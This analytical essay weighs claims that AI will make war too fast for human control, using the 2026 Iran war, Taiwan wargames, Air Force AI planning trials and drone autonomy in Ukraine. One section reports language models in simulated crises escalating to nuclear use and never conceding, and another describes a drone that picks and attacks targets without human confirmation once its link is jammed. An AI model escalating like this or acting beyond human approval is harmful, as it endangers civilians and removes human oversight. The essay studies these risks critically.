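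Trump denied that a munitions shortage was a reason. He said the United States had more munitions than any other country and "far more than we need", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US officials claim munitions shortage wouldn't hinder renewed Iran strikes*. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that Caine thought a shortage would add risk but not prevent an attack. Admiral Cooper of Central Command reportedly agreed, arguing that American strikes would destroy much of Iran's ability to launch missiles and so reduce the need for interceptors.

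Earlier denials were just as firm. In March Trump called American munitions "virtually unlimited". Defence officials said stocks were sufficient, though the Congressional Research Service (2026) noted that they did not distinguish bombs from missiles and interceptors. In May the Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell told Altman that the military had everything it needed. These statements are true of ordinary bombs and shells, which the Council on Foreign Relations agrees are plentiful, but they are hard to reconcile with how officials handled scarcer weapons. The acting Navy secretary, Hung Cao, told senators in May that the United States had paused arms sales to Taiwan to make sure it had enough munitions for the war. By August the Pentagon had moved weapons from Asia and Europe to the Middle East.

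If the reports about July are right, the number of interceptors limited an American campaign at the strategic level. Trump and his advisers had days to decide, and deciding faster would not have given them more Patriot interceptors.

### Forecasts of a war over Taiwan

CSIS had warned of such shortages three years earlier. In January 2023 it published the results of a wargame in which its analysts played out a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times. *Empty Bins in a Wartime Environment*, a report on the American arms industry by Seth Jones of CSIS, used the games that same month. In a typical game the United States fired more than 5,000 long-range missiles in three weeks and ran out of long-range anti-ship missiles within the first week. According to Defense One, CSIS's warning about the first week also covered Patriot, THAAD and Navy interceptors.

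The Iran war supports the warning about factories but does not test the claim about the first week. American forces fired roughly 2,200 long-range missiles at Iran in 39 days, or about 56 a day, compared with about 240 a day in the Taiwan games. China also has much stronger air defences than Iran, so American aircraft might never get close enough to switch to cheap bombs.

The stock formula gives a rough idea of how much the Iran war reduced readiness. The United States started the year with about 7,500 Tomahawks and JASSMs, enough for about 32 days at the rate in the Taiwan games. At the ceasefire it had about 5,400, enough for 23 days. Either stock would run short sooner in the places that needed it, because the missiles are spread around the world. *US missile shortages create a range problem, report shows* (Fletcher, 2026) describes a November CSIS analysis, according to which the military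 may have to fall back on weapons that reach less than 300 miles.

Cancian worked on both the wargames and the estimates for Iran, so the two are not fully independent, but others reached similar conclusions. General Randy George, then the Army's chief of staff, warned before the war that the shortage of missile defence munitions would last into 2030, according to CBS News' *Ousted general warned of years-long missile defense shortage before Iran war*.

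Cancian told PBS in *U.S. will need years to replenish stockpiles of advanced weapons* that stocks are thin because American planners assumed at the end of the Cold War that future wars would be short and regional. A government that believed Lacey's forecast of decisive early battles could easily repeat the mistake by buying weapons for those battles and neglecting the fighting that follows.

### Whether machines simplify supply

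Allen and Husain claimed that replacing soldiers with machines would simplify logistics, because machines need mainly energy and ammunition. In the Iran war, ammunition was the hardest thing to supply. The war is an imperfect test of their claim because it was an air campaign with few soldiers fighting on the ground, but a simple calculation suggests that the claim is doubtful on land too.

Suppose a battalion of 600 soldiers needs 20 kilograms of food and water per person each day, or 12 tonnes in total. If drones replace 500 of them, the remaining 100 operators and mechanics need only 2 tonnes. If the battalion also uses 500 one-way drones a day, each weighing 10 kilograms, it needs 7 tonnes in all, which is still less than the original 12. At 1,500 drones a day, it needs 17 tonnes. (The calculation leaves out the replaced soldiers' ammunition, which might be several tonnes.) Machines simplify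 supply when the fighting is slow, but Allen and Husain expected combat to be extremely fast.

Copying an autonomous aircraft's software saves years of pilot training, but replacing a lost aircraft still requires building another one. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the United States has lost roughly a quarter of its MQ-9 Reaper drones. The Reaper carries no crew to feed or rescue, but it supplies much of the video that targeting software searches, so having fewer Reapers in the air leaves less video to search.

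### Cheap drones as a reply

The obvious way around a shortage of expensive missiles is to build cheap ones. The American LUCAS drone, copied from Iran's Shahed-136, costs $35,000 and flies about 500 miles. The military can buy 74 LUCAS drones for the price of one JASSM. Together they carry almost 3,000 pounds of warheads, three times the JASSM's payload, but each 40-pound warhead would do little damage to a bunker or a large bridge. The drones suit soft targets such as radars, fuel tanks and parked aircraft.

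Cheap weapons can let a country keep firing considerably longer if it has enough of them. In May the Pentagon announced agreements to buy 10,000 low-cost cruise missiles, according to Small Wars Journal's *Part 4* (2026). At the rate of fire in the Taiwan war games, these would last about six weeks on their own. But the United States did not have enough LUCAS drones to match Iran's salvos this year, and experts cited in *There's no shortcut to replenish US munitions stockpiles* (Novelly and Williams, 2026) said low-cost munitions would not fix the shortage immediately.

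Even simple weapons need working factories. The Army put nearly $500 million into an artillery shell plant in Texas that failed to make a key part, according to TWZ's *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*. The failure set back the plan to make 100,000 shells a month. Drones need motors, electronics and often batteries, and China makes most of the world's lithium-ion batteries. Ukraine has shown that a country at war can make small drones in huge numbers, but most of them fly only about 20 miles, too short to have been much use against Iran.

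Weapons also have to be transported to a distant battlefield. If each of the 10,000 drones in Lacey's swarm weighs 80 kilograms, the swarm weighs 800 tonnes, and a large transport aircraft that carries 70 tonnes needs 12 flights to deliver it. If the enemy destroyed the swarm, Lacey's AI agent could order a replacement in a second, but delivering it would take another 12 flights unless the drones were already stored nearby.

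Cheap drones also use up the defender's stocks. Iran fired more than 2,000 drones in the first four days. The United States rarely used Patriots against them, but it had too few cheap interceptors, so it sometimes fired air-to-air missiles that cost about $1 million each. The armed forces now have cheaper options, such as laser-guided rockets and small drones that crash into incoming drones. If these work at scale, both sides can fight longer, and the pace will depend more on how many drones each can build and deliver.

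### Computing as a supply problem

An army must also supply the computers and electricity its software needs, but for a headquarters this burden is modest. A rack of servers that draws 40 kilowatts uses 960 kilowatt-hours a day. A diesel generator would burn about 270 litres to produce that, roughly a seventh of an Abrams tank's fuel capacity. Cooling would add to the total, but a battalion of tanks would still use far more fuel than the computers directing it.

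Drones that choose their own targets need a processor on board, and a one-way drone destroys its processor when it attacks. At 5,000 attacks a day, a 39-day campaign would use up 195,000 processors. Phone makers buy more than a billion a year, so an army could obtain 195,000 fairly easily in peacetime. It would be harder during a war over Taiwan, because Taiwanese factories make most of the world's most advanced chips. Older chips can run simple recognition software, and governments can stockpile chips more easily than batteries, which slowly degrade.

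The largest models run in distant data centres that serve many users, so a force that depends on them needs a working data link and has to compete for computing power. Computing still limits tempo less than the supply of missiles does, at least until an enemy cuts the link or bombs the chip factories.

### Whether scarcity makes the opening hours decisive

Scarcity seems to count against the hyperwar thesis, because a war that begins at machine speed has to slow down when the missiles run low. But scarcity also makes early success more valuable. If neither side can replace its missiles, destroying the enemy's before they are fired may affect the outcome more than months of later fighting.

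Suppose two sides each have 100 launchers with ten missiles apiece. One side strikes first with 150 missiles, and one in three destroys a full launcher. The enemy loses 50 launchers and 500 missiles, leaving it with 500 missiles against the attacker's 850. If the attacker waits until the launchers have dispersed, only one missile in ten may hit, and the same strike destroys 15 launchers and 150 missiles, as many as the attacker fired. When years of missile production could be lost in the first hour, a commander has a strong reason to let software pick the targets. A government also has a reason to attack before its rival does, the danger Horowitz described in *When Speed Kills*.

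The Iran war gives this argument some support. According to CSIS, Iran fired about 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days, and its launches had fallen by 90 per cent after a week. Drone launches fell by 83 per cent. American and Israeli strikes on launchers must have caused some of the fall, but Iran may also have been saving missiles, and the public figures do not separate the two causes. Cooper's view that new strikes would ease the interceptor shortage rests on the same reasoning.

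But the opening did not decide the war. In July, more than four months after the war began, Iran could still fire missiles that killed Americans, and the United States had fewer interceptors left to stop them. That shortage reportedly made the side that did best in the first week hesitate. A fast opening also does not require fast decisions about every target. Planners can choose air bases, depots and factories weeks in advance, and people can approve each one. Machine speed helps most against mobile launchers, which may disperse within minutes.

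When missiles are scarce, it can even be better to wait before firing at a mobile launcher. In the example of the truck near the trees with no civilians nearby, firing at once was worth 5.5 and waiting for a second look was worth 5.1. Those figures left out the value of using the missile elsewhere. If that value is *M*, firing at once is worth 5.5 − *M*. Waiting is worth 5.1 − 0.6*M*, because 40 per cent of the trucks escape and the officer then keeps the missile. Waiting is therefore better whenever *M* is greater than 1. If *M* is 2, waiting is worth 3.9 and firing at once is worth 3.5. The second look also catches more of the decoys that an enemy will put out to use up a short stock faster.

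Missile defence leaves no time to check whether one interceptor has hit before firing another, so a force with a limited supply must choose how many to fire at each missile. If each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of hitting, firing two at every incoming missile lets 4 per cent through, and firing one lets 20 per cent through. With 250 interceptors, a force can engage 125 missiles and expect five to get through, or engage 250 and expect 50. Software can apply either rule instantly, but commanders have to choose the rule beforehand, along with which places to leave undefended. They can revise the rule every day as they count the remaining interceptors.

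Governments can also reduce the reward for a quick first strike. If a country disperses and hides its missiles before a war, the attacker in the earlier example gets the even exchange no matter how early it fires. Larger stocks of cheap weapons have a similar effect, because losing 500 missiles matters less to a country that has 10,000. Both measures take years to prepare, but they give commanders more time to decide once the fighting starts.

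## How far decisions speed up at the tactical, operational and strategic levels

How long people have to decide in war, and how much time AI can save them, depends on whether the decision is tactical, operational or strategic. The table compares a typical decision at each level.

| | Tactical | Operational | Strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Typical decision** | Whether to fire at a truck before it reaches the trees | Whether to use next week's flights against launchers or bridges | Whether to attack launchers in a neighbouring state |
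| **Usual time** | Seconds to minutes | Hours to days | Days to months |
| **Slowest step** | Identification, approval or the weapon's flight | Moving and supplying units | Agreement among ministers and allies, or with the enemy |
| **What AI shortens** | Recognition, aiming and the choice of weapon | Gathering data, comparing plans and writing orders | Reading intelligence and drafting options |
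| **What remains** | Flight time and the risk to civilians | Travel, fuel, repairs and the choice of priorities | Consent, bargaining and responsibility |

Tactical decisions are usually faster than strategic ones, but there are exceptions. A patrol may watch a house for days before anyone fires, and a president warned of a nuclear attack may have only minutes to decide how to respond.

### Dogfights and human reaction time

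In close air combat, human reaction time limits performance. A fighter flying at 200 metres a second covers 100 metres in half a second, more than six times the length of an F-16. A pilot who needs that half-second to notice a turn and respond is aiming where the target no longer is. If software responds in a twentieth of a second, the target has moved only 10 metres.

DARPA has studied this kind of fighting in its Air Combat Evolution programme. The programme's best-known result is the simulated contest of August 2020 that Husain cites, in which software from the small contractor Heron Systems won all five fights against a human F-16 pilot. According to Fortune (2020), one of the software's strengths was aiming its guns more accurately at high speed.

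The contest favoured the software in other ways. Overt Defense's *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale* (2020) notes that the program had perfect information about both aircraft, which the organisers could only partly reproduce for Banger. Training rules also limit how close fighters may come to each other and the angles from which they may shoot. Both sides routinely broke these limits, but Banger said in Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential for Teaming with Humans* that years of obeying them had made him reluctant to take shots that the program took freely. He changed tactics in the fifth fight and dropped to the minimum permitted altitude. The program could not adapt in return because the rules did not let it learn during the event.

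Moving from simulation to a real aircraft took less than three years. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes how developers loaded their software into the X-62A, a modified F-16, in December 2022. The following year the X-62A fought a human-piloted F-16 at close range, which DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls the first test of its kind. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A but never had to take over during 21 test flights, according to AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight*. Officials would not tell Breaking Defense how often the AI won, citing national security. The flights are good evidence that software can safely control a fighter in a dogfight, but outsiders cannot tell whether it still beats people outside a simulator.

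By July 2026 the Air Force was flying ordinary F-16s with a kit that lets the pilot hand control to an AI agent by flipping a switch (DARPA, 2026). The next goal is combat beyond visual range with several aircraft on each side, where quick reactions matter less because a missile may take a minute to arrive. Pilots have to work out which distant aircraft are hostile and coordinate their attacks. Software may help a great deal with both, but DARPA's programme manager said many hard questions remained about how well combat AI performs, and how far people can trust it, in the confusion of real war.

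### Staff planning in the DASH experiments

Above the level of a single engagement, the best measurements come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of experiments that began in 2025. Software companies get about two weeks to build tools that help battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft and assign them tasks. Several experiments tested courses of action, outline plans for problems such as striking a set of targets or rerouting aircraft from a damaged base. These problems are small compared with a campaign, but they involve the same kind of staff work.

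In the second experiment, human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) puts the difference in speed at 400-fold. But Major General Robert Claude said that not all the AI plans would work. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The U.S. Air Force's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, rates the tools as accurate as people and adds that changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent. Both accounts can be true if the human plans were faulty about as often.

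Checking for subtle errors can use up much of the time saved. If an officer needs two minutes to check a plan, checking all ten takes 20 minutes, longer than the human staff took to write three. If the officer needs only one workable plan, and 70 per cent of the plans are workable, finding one takes about three minutes on average. The time saved depends on whether the commander will accept any workable plan or wants to compare them all.

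The third experiment, in autumn 2025, produced a more impressive result. In the Air Force's account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports that people typically took about 19 minutes and that 48 per cent of their courses of action were viable and tactically valid. AI systems took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best system's plans were valid. If 19 minutes is the time for one plan, people needed about 40 minutes for each valid plan, so counting only valid plans roughly doubles AI's speed advantage.

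Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, explained the low human score in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave people problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and put them under time pressure. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and people forgot or misremembered them. The company with the best score had also reformatted all the data so its software could use it. A headquarters with its own naval and electronic warfare specialists would probably score well above 48 per cent, although staffs in real wars also face unfamiliar problems and too much to read.

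Ohlund added that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in producing a plan that units can carry out. If every step took the same amount of time, eliminating one would shorten the process by less than 8 per cent.

Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes a follow-up experiment in May 2026 that joined three planning functions. One tool recommended what to do about a target, another ranked the weapons or other means of doing it, and a third added the support the mission would need. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier and could now complete five or six in that time. This is one officer's estimate, and his team had also had a week of practice. Still, a five- or sixfold gain across several functions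 is probably closer to what staff would notice than a 400-fold gain in one.

A finished plan may also have to wait for someone with the authority to order it. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund says that an Air Force battle manager cannot order an attack in space or cyberspace and can only prepare the options for a commander who can.

### Faster plans and slow movement

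A ship, like the tank battalion that still had to refuel, gains little from instant planning. A voyage of 1,500 nautical miles at 20 knots takes about three days, and instant planning gets the ship there sooner only if it would otherwise have waited in port for orders.

An army brigade has a similar problem. A thousand vehicles driving 50 metres apart on one road form a column 50 kilometres long. At 25 kilometres an hour, the last vehicle arrives two hours after the first, no matter how quickly the headquarters writes the order. If the headquarters revised its plan every ten minutes, the column could not turn around that often, and trying would probably leave vehicles blocking one another.

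A better plan can help even when planning faster does not. If software finds three usable roads and divides the column equally among them, the gap between the first and last vehicles falls from two hours to 40 minutes. It might also identify a bridge on the obvious route that is too weak for tanks. The Air Force seems to be moving in this direction. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley said the latest DASH scenario included geography, logistics and rules of engagement that changed during the exercise. Ohlund said in the same piece that the future of battle management was not just about reacting faster, and that the experiments now presented problems with no perfect answer.

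Very good plans from an AI may take longer to approve because they can look strange to the officers who review them. *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) compares future AI advice with General Ulysses Grant's plan to capture Vicksburg in 1863. Grant's subordinate William Sherman thought it reckless to cut the army loose from its supply lines, but Grant did so and won. Sherman knew Grant and could trust him, but an officer may have no such reason to trust a strange plan from a machine. The paper also cites a 2024 Carnegie Endowment simulation of a Taiwan crisis, in which leaders slowed down to question the AI's reasoning.

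They propose giving the same problem to several independently developed AI systems. A recommendation would reach the commander only if the systems agreed, and officers would review any disagreement. This would catch many errors peculiar to one system, but systems trained on similar data may make the same mistake. The other systems would also be likely to reject an original plan like Grant's, so the officers reviewing the disagreement would face the same difficulty as before.

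### Why governments take their time

Strategic decisions are slow partly because many people have to agree to them. A government may need a parliament's vote, an ally's airfields or a neighbour's permission to fly over its territory. AI can draft a request for help in seconds, but the ally's ministers still have to decide whether to join the war.

Governments also use delay to think and to bargain. American officials showed President Kennedy photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba on 16 October 1962, and many of his advisers at first favoured an air strike. Six days later he announced a naval blockade instead, which gave the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev time to turn ships back and negotiate. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that the recorded deliberations of Kennedy's advisers fill 43 hours. Software could have summarised the intelligence in minutes, but the advisers needed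 much of that time to change their minds. But the delay also let Soviet crews keep working on the missile sites.

Even a few minutes can matter. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack with its highest level of confidence. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and did not pass it on as an attack. He was right, as the Irregular Warfare Center recounts: sunlight on clouds had set off the satellites' alarm. Whether a government can safely wait depends mainly on whether its weapons would survive a first strike. If enough of them are on submarines at sea, it can wait to find out whether the warning is true and still retaliate. If they are all in the open, an hour's delay could leave it with nothing to fire, and faster analysis of the warning would help a great deal.

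### How a fast engagement forces a slow decision

Leaders can lose time to deliberate even if nobody automates their decisions. Suppose a drone swarm is hunting missile launchers near a border, and one drone follows a launcher into a neighbouring state and destroys it. Ministers might have argued for weeks about whether to attack that country, but after the strike they can only decide how to respond, for example by apologising, threatening or preparing for war. Unlike a flash war, this does not require two automated forces to react to each other.

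Faster fighting would also cause political crises more often. Suppose, for illustration, that one attack in 10,000 causes a crisis. A force making 500 attacks a day would cause one every 20 days on average, and a force making 5,000 would cause one every two days. If ministers need three days to settle each crisis with their allies, they could keep up with the slower force but not the faster one.

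The think tank RAND explored these problems in a wargame published in 2020 as part of *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. The players represented China, the United States and its allies in a future East Asia where they all had many autonomous systems. An article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan describes the moves.

China's AI directed a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the American side. When the blockade failed, China turned to submarines and drones and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. The Japanese and American forces then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China fired missiles at the Japanese and American fleets. The fleets withdrew with casualties, and China declared victory. The American side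 said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, but misunderstanding seems at least as important as speed in the sequence of moves. Nobody could tell what the one-ship blockade meant, and a slower machine could have ordered it too. China may also have thought that attacks on empty vehicles carried little risk.

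From the game, RAND also judged that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and mostly uncrewed machines are exposed to attack. The riskiest combination was machines making the decisions with people exposed, which was roughly China's position. But the more cautious American and Japanese approach let China take the military initiative. These findings come from one exploratory game, whose players had to imagine how future machines would behave.

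Governments can keep some of this pressure from reaching them by limiting what autonomous weapons may do. The Belfer Center expects that senior American policymakers would restrict such weapons during a Chinese blockade of Taiwan because of the risk of escalation. A blockade may last for months, so people would usually have time to approve each attack.

### Language models in simulated crises

In an early study from 2024, summarised by Stanford HAI, Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the leaders in a wargame. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and sometimes they used nuclear weapons. The most escalatory model was the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that rewards answers people prefer.

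*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers described the scenario.

Payne's own study used newer models and much longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each led one of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose simultaneously from 30 options,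 ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the program sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more escalatory one.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear attack was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice turned a lesser nuclear action by GPT-5.2 into an all-out attack. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available, large or small. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and attacks.

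GPT-5.2 was cautious in open-ended games and lost every match against the other models. When games had a fixed last turn, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won 75 per cent of its matches. Claude won all its open-ended matches but only a third of those with deadlines. A model that looks restrained in one test may therefore give very different advice under a deadline.

This is weaker evidence about machine-speed war than it appears, because the deadline limited the number of turns, not the time for thinking. The study therefore tested how models behave when they have a last chance to avoid defeat. The scenarios with deadlines also had different stories, and Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

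The scoring matters even more, because the side that escalated further on a turn generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that made a concession would usually have lost territory, and the game had no allies to reassure, no public to protect and no later negotiation in which the concession might help. The models' refusal to concede is therefore less alarming than it first seems, although human players might still have refused to use nuclear weapons.

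Another problem with using such games to predict wars is that they have no human players. An article in War on the Rocks argues that wargames are valuable because they record how people with particular careers, beliefs and attitudes to risk respond to a crisis. Games between AI models can show how a model might advise a leader, but not whether the leader would listen. Payne says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to do so. It predicts that AI will raise the danger of nuclear war indirectly, through arms races, miscalculation and the pressure of machine speed on human leaders.

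### Where each version of the thesis fits

The weak version of the hyperwar thesis, that some engagements are too fast for a person to approve every shot, fits close air combat as well as missile defence. The middle version, in which machines make most tactical decisions, is plausible where opposing forces are close together and targets disappear quickly. It is less convincing for strikes where the weapon takes several minutes to arrive.

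Speed alone gives little support to the strong version of the thesis, in which machines run campaigns. A plan may take seconds to write, but ships and brigades need hours or days to carry it out, and a commander can use that time to review it. At the strategic level none of the three versions fits well, and even Lacey leaves the decision to start a war to people.

More capable AI could change operational planning before it changes much else. A headquarters works mainly with maps, documents and data, so it can adopt better software without waiting for new aircraft or sensors. Developers can also test plans in simulation. In about a year, they went from automating single functions to linking three. If software could do all 13 planning steps well, the time to produce an air tasking order might fall from three or four days towards the time needed to prepare the aircraft and crews.

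A commander might then delegate because the machine's plans were better rather than faster. If AI plans succeeded twice as often as human ones, an officer who kept rewriting them would lose more battles, even with a week to think about each. Machines could therefore come to run campaigns even if combat had not become too fast for people. But commanders would find it much harder to establish that a machine was better than people at planning campaigns than that it was better at dogfighting. Two aircraft can fight hundreds of practice duels, each with a clear winner, while a campaign happens once, and it may take months to discover whether the plan was good.

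## The Russia-Ukraine war as a test of the thesis

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine is in its fifth year, and both armies have automated parts of their kill chains while fighting each other. No other war offers as much evidence about what happens when two large forces both learn to strike faster. If the more ambitious versions of the hyperwar thesis are right, four things should be visible by now:

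- Strikes have become so fast that human approval is the main delay.
- Commanders are removing people from decisions to keep up with the enemy.
- The side that strikes faster is winning ground.
- The campaign is speeding up along with the engagements.

Strikes have become much faster. The other three predictions have done badly so far, although the thesis's defenders have a reasonable reply.

### How much faster the strikes became

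*Russia's Artillery War in Ukraine*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that when the Russian system of drones and artillery-locating radar worked well, it could go from detection to impact in three minutes. Other strikes took 30 minutes. RUSI regards three minutes as close to the physical limit, because a shell fired at a target 25 kilometres away is in the air for 75 seconds.

Ukraine's best-known early improvement was GIS Arta, an application that sends each request for fire to the most suitable guns nearby. It reportedly cut some response times from 20 minutes to less than one, though that figure, like the 20 seconds at Project Convergence, probably excludes the shell's flight time. New America's *How Ukraine's "Uber for Artillery" is Leading the Software War Against Russia* puts more weight on Ukrainian guns being able to set up, fire and leave within minutes rather than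 hours. This helped the gunners survive on parts of the front where Russian artillery outnumbered them 20 to one.

Delta, Ukraine's main battle-management system, covers far more than artillery. According to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, a volunteer group began it in 2016 and the armed forces officially adopted it in August 2024. It puts drone video, intercepted radio traffic and satellite images on one map, and a module called Target Hub divides targets among neighbouring units. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes*, which relays a New York Times report from August, says that Delta cut the time between detection and strike from about 20 minutes to between three and five. Epstein (2025), in *Ukraine's Digital Battle Mgmt Tool Can Spot, Target, Strike In 2 Minutes*, reported that strikes often came within two minutes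 of detection.

These figures come mostly from people who use or promote the system, and nobody has published how many strikes they cover. They are still plausible, because of the thousands of drones Ukraine keeps flying around the clock much more than the software. A small attack drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers less than seven kilometres in four minutes, so a strike that quick needs a drone already in the air or a crew close to the target. Constant surveillance puts the drone within reach, and Delta is used to direct the right crew to the target.

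The Ukrainian government's UNITED24 Media reports that Delta's software detects 70 per cent of enemy equipment in an average of 2.2 seconds, so recognition is no longer a large part of the delay for that equipment. No public source shows how much of the remaining time is spent on human approval. If an officer needs ten seconds to approve a four-minute strike, removing the officer would save about 4 per cent of the time. If approval takes two minutes, removing it would halve the time, and the first prediction would look much more plausible.

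### What a drone does when its link fails

Most attack drones at the front are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using live video from the drone's camera. Their weak point is the radio link, which tends to fail near the end of the flight, when the drone drops low behind trees and hills and gets close to jammers that protect the target.

Terminal guidance automates that last stretch. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a drone made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. The pilot flew it towards a car that an employee was driving and selected the car on a monitor. When a red flash showed that the software had locked on, he let go of the control stick. A small computer on the drone kept finding the car in each new image and steered towards it. The software steers for about the last 500 metres,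 which takes about 18 seconds at 100 kilometres an hour.

Kateryna Bondar interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officers, officials and manufacturers for CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025. She found that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that successfully engage a target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. A unit could often destroy a target with one or two drones rather than eight or nine. New operators could learn to use such drones in half an hour to a day.

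A rough calculation shows how one component could make such a difference. Suppose 85 per cent of drones get within 500 metres of the target, the link lasts for the rest of the flight in only 20 per cent of those cases, and the pilot then hits nine times out of ten. The overall success rate is 0.85 × 0.2 × 0.9, or about 15 per cent. If software that doesn't need the link takes over for the last 500 metres and aims as well as the pilot, the rate is 0.85 × 0.9, or about 77 per cent. The improvement in this example comes from the software still receiving the camera's images after the pilot has lost them, not from faster reactions.

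Bondar's figures are not from a controlled trial, and manufacturers have an interest in high ones. Crews may also save their better drones for better targets. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, who do field research in Ukraine for RUSI, report in *Ukraine War Tactics In 2024* (2025) that between 60 and 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets. That means 20 to 40 per cent arrived, a somewhat higher starting point than Bondar's, which makes the improvement closer to twofold or threefold than fivefold. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, cites a Russian claim, which nobody outside Russia can check, that the Lancet, a larger attack drone, hit its target 77.7 per cent of the time.

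Few drones carried the new guidance at first. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about 0.5 per cent of the almost 2 million drones it was building that year. The share has since grown. One Ukrainian company had reportedly delivered more than 50,000 guidance modules by early 2026, though that is still only 2.5 per cent of the 2024 total. In June, Reuters' *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026) reported that pilots still flew most drones.

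### Who still chooses the target

Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, told Reuters that Ukraine's principle is to keep a human in the loop for combat decisions. The Fourth Law's test team likewise told NPR that people select the target. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard similarly calls the current state "task-level autonomy", meaning that software tracks, navigates and steers but does not run the whole attack.

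Even operations without soldiers on the ground have relied on people. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones instead of infantry. The robots cleared mines and fired machine guns. The attack resembled the combat Allen and Husain describe, but human operators steered the machines remotely.

At least one important exception is the Hornet, a $10,000 attack drone from a company founded by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. According to The Insider's *General AI*, the drone's software compares its camera footage with reference images and looks for details such as tracks, black military number plates and the letters V and Z that Russian troops paint on vehicles. It ranks the possible targets, and an operator only has to confirm one. If the Hornet loses contact with the operator, it selects a target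 and attacks without human confirmation.

In those attacks, people set the conditions before launch but are then out of the loop, and the weapon chooses its own targets. The Hornet is best known for strikes on the roads that link Russia to occupied Crimea, where military lorries share the road with civilian ones, so the reliability of those painted letters matters a great deal.

The Hornet is nevertheless weaker support for the thesis than it seems. The competitive argument is that people are too slow, but the Hornet waits for its operator unless the link fails. Jamming removes the person from the decision, and would do so even if both armies took an hour over every strike. A link that nobody could jam would remove this reason for autonomy, but it would not solve a shortage of time.

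Ruzic writes that Russian target-selection software works without meaningful human review. If so, Russia has gone further than Ukraine says it has gone itself, but the article gives no count of attacks made this way.

### Why faster killing did not produce faster movement

The front line has moved extremely slowly. Barros and Stepanenko (2026), analysts at the Institute for the Study of War, calculate that Russian forces took an average of 13.2 square kilometres a day in 2025 and 2.9 in the first four months of 2026. In April they lost more ground than they gained, for the first time since summer 2023. Their losses exceeded their gains again in September, October and November. Ukraine regained 88 square kilometres in November, according to Костенко (2026).

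Dividing these areas by the length of the front, about 1,200 kilometres, gives the average distance that the whole line moved each day.

| Period | Russian net change per day | Average movement of the front |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | +13.2 km² | 11 metres a day |
| January to April 2026 | +2.9 km² | 2.4 metres a day |
| April 2026 | −3.9 km² | 3.2 metres a day, backwards |
| November 2026 | −2.9 km² | 2.4 metres a day, backwards |

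Most of the front is quiet at any one time, so troops in the main attacks moved faster than this. If all the Russian gains of 2025 had come on 150 kilometres of front, the advance there would have averaged 88 metres a day, about a minute's walk.

The latest weekly figures show how local the fighting has become. In the newsletter *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, the analyst Jomini of the West (2026) measured the distance from Russian-held ground to an important road north of Dobropillia, a town in the Donetsk region. It was 1.4 kilometres on 23 November and still 1.4 kilometres a week later, although the two sides had fought an average of 147 ground engagements a day along the whole front.

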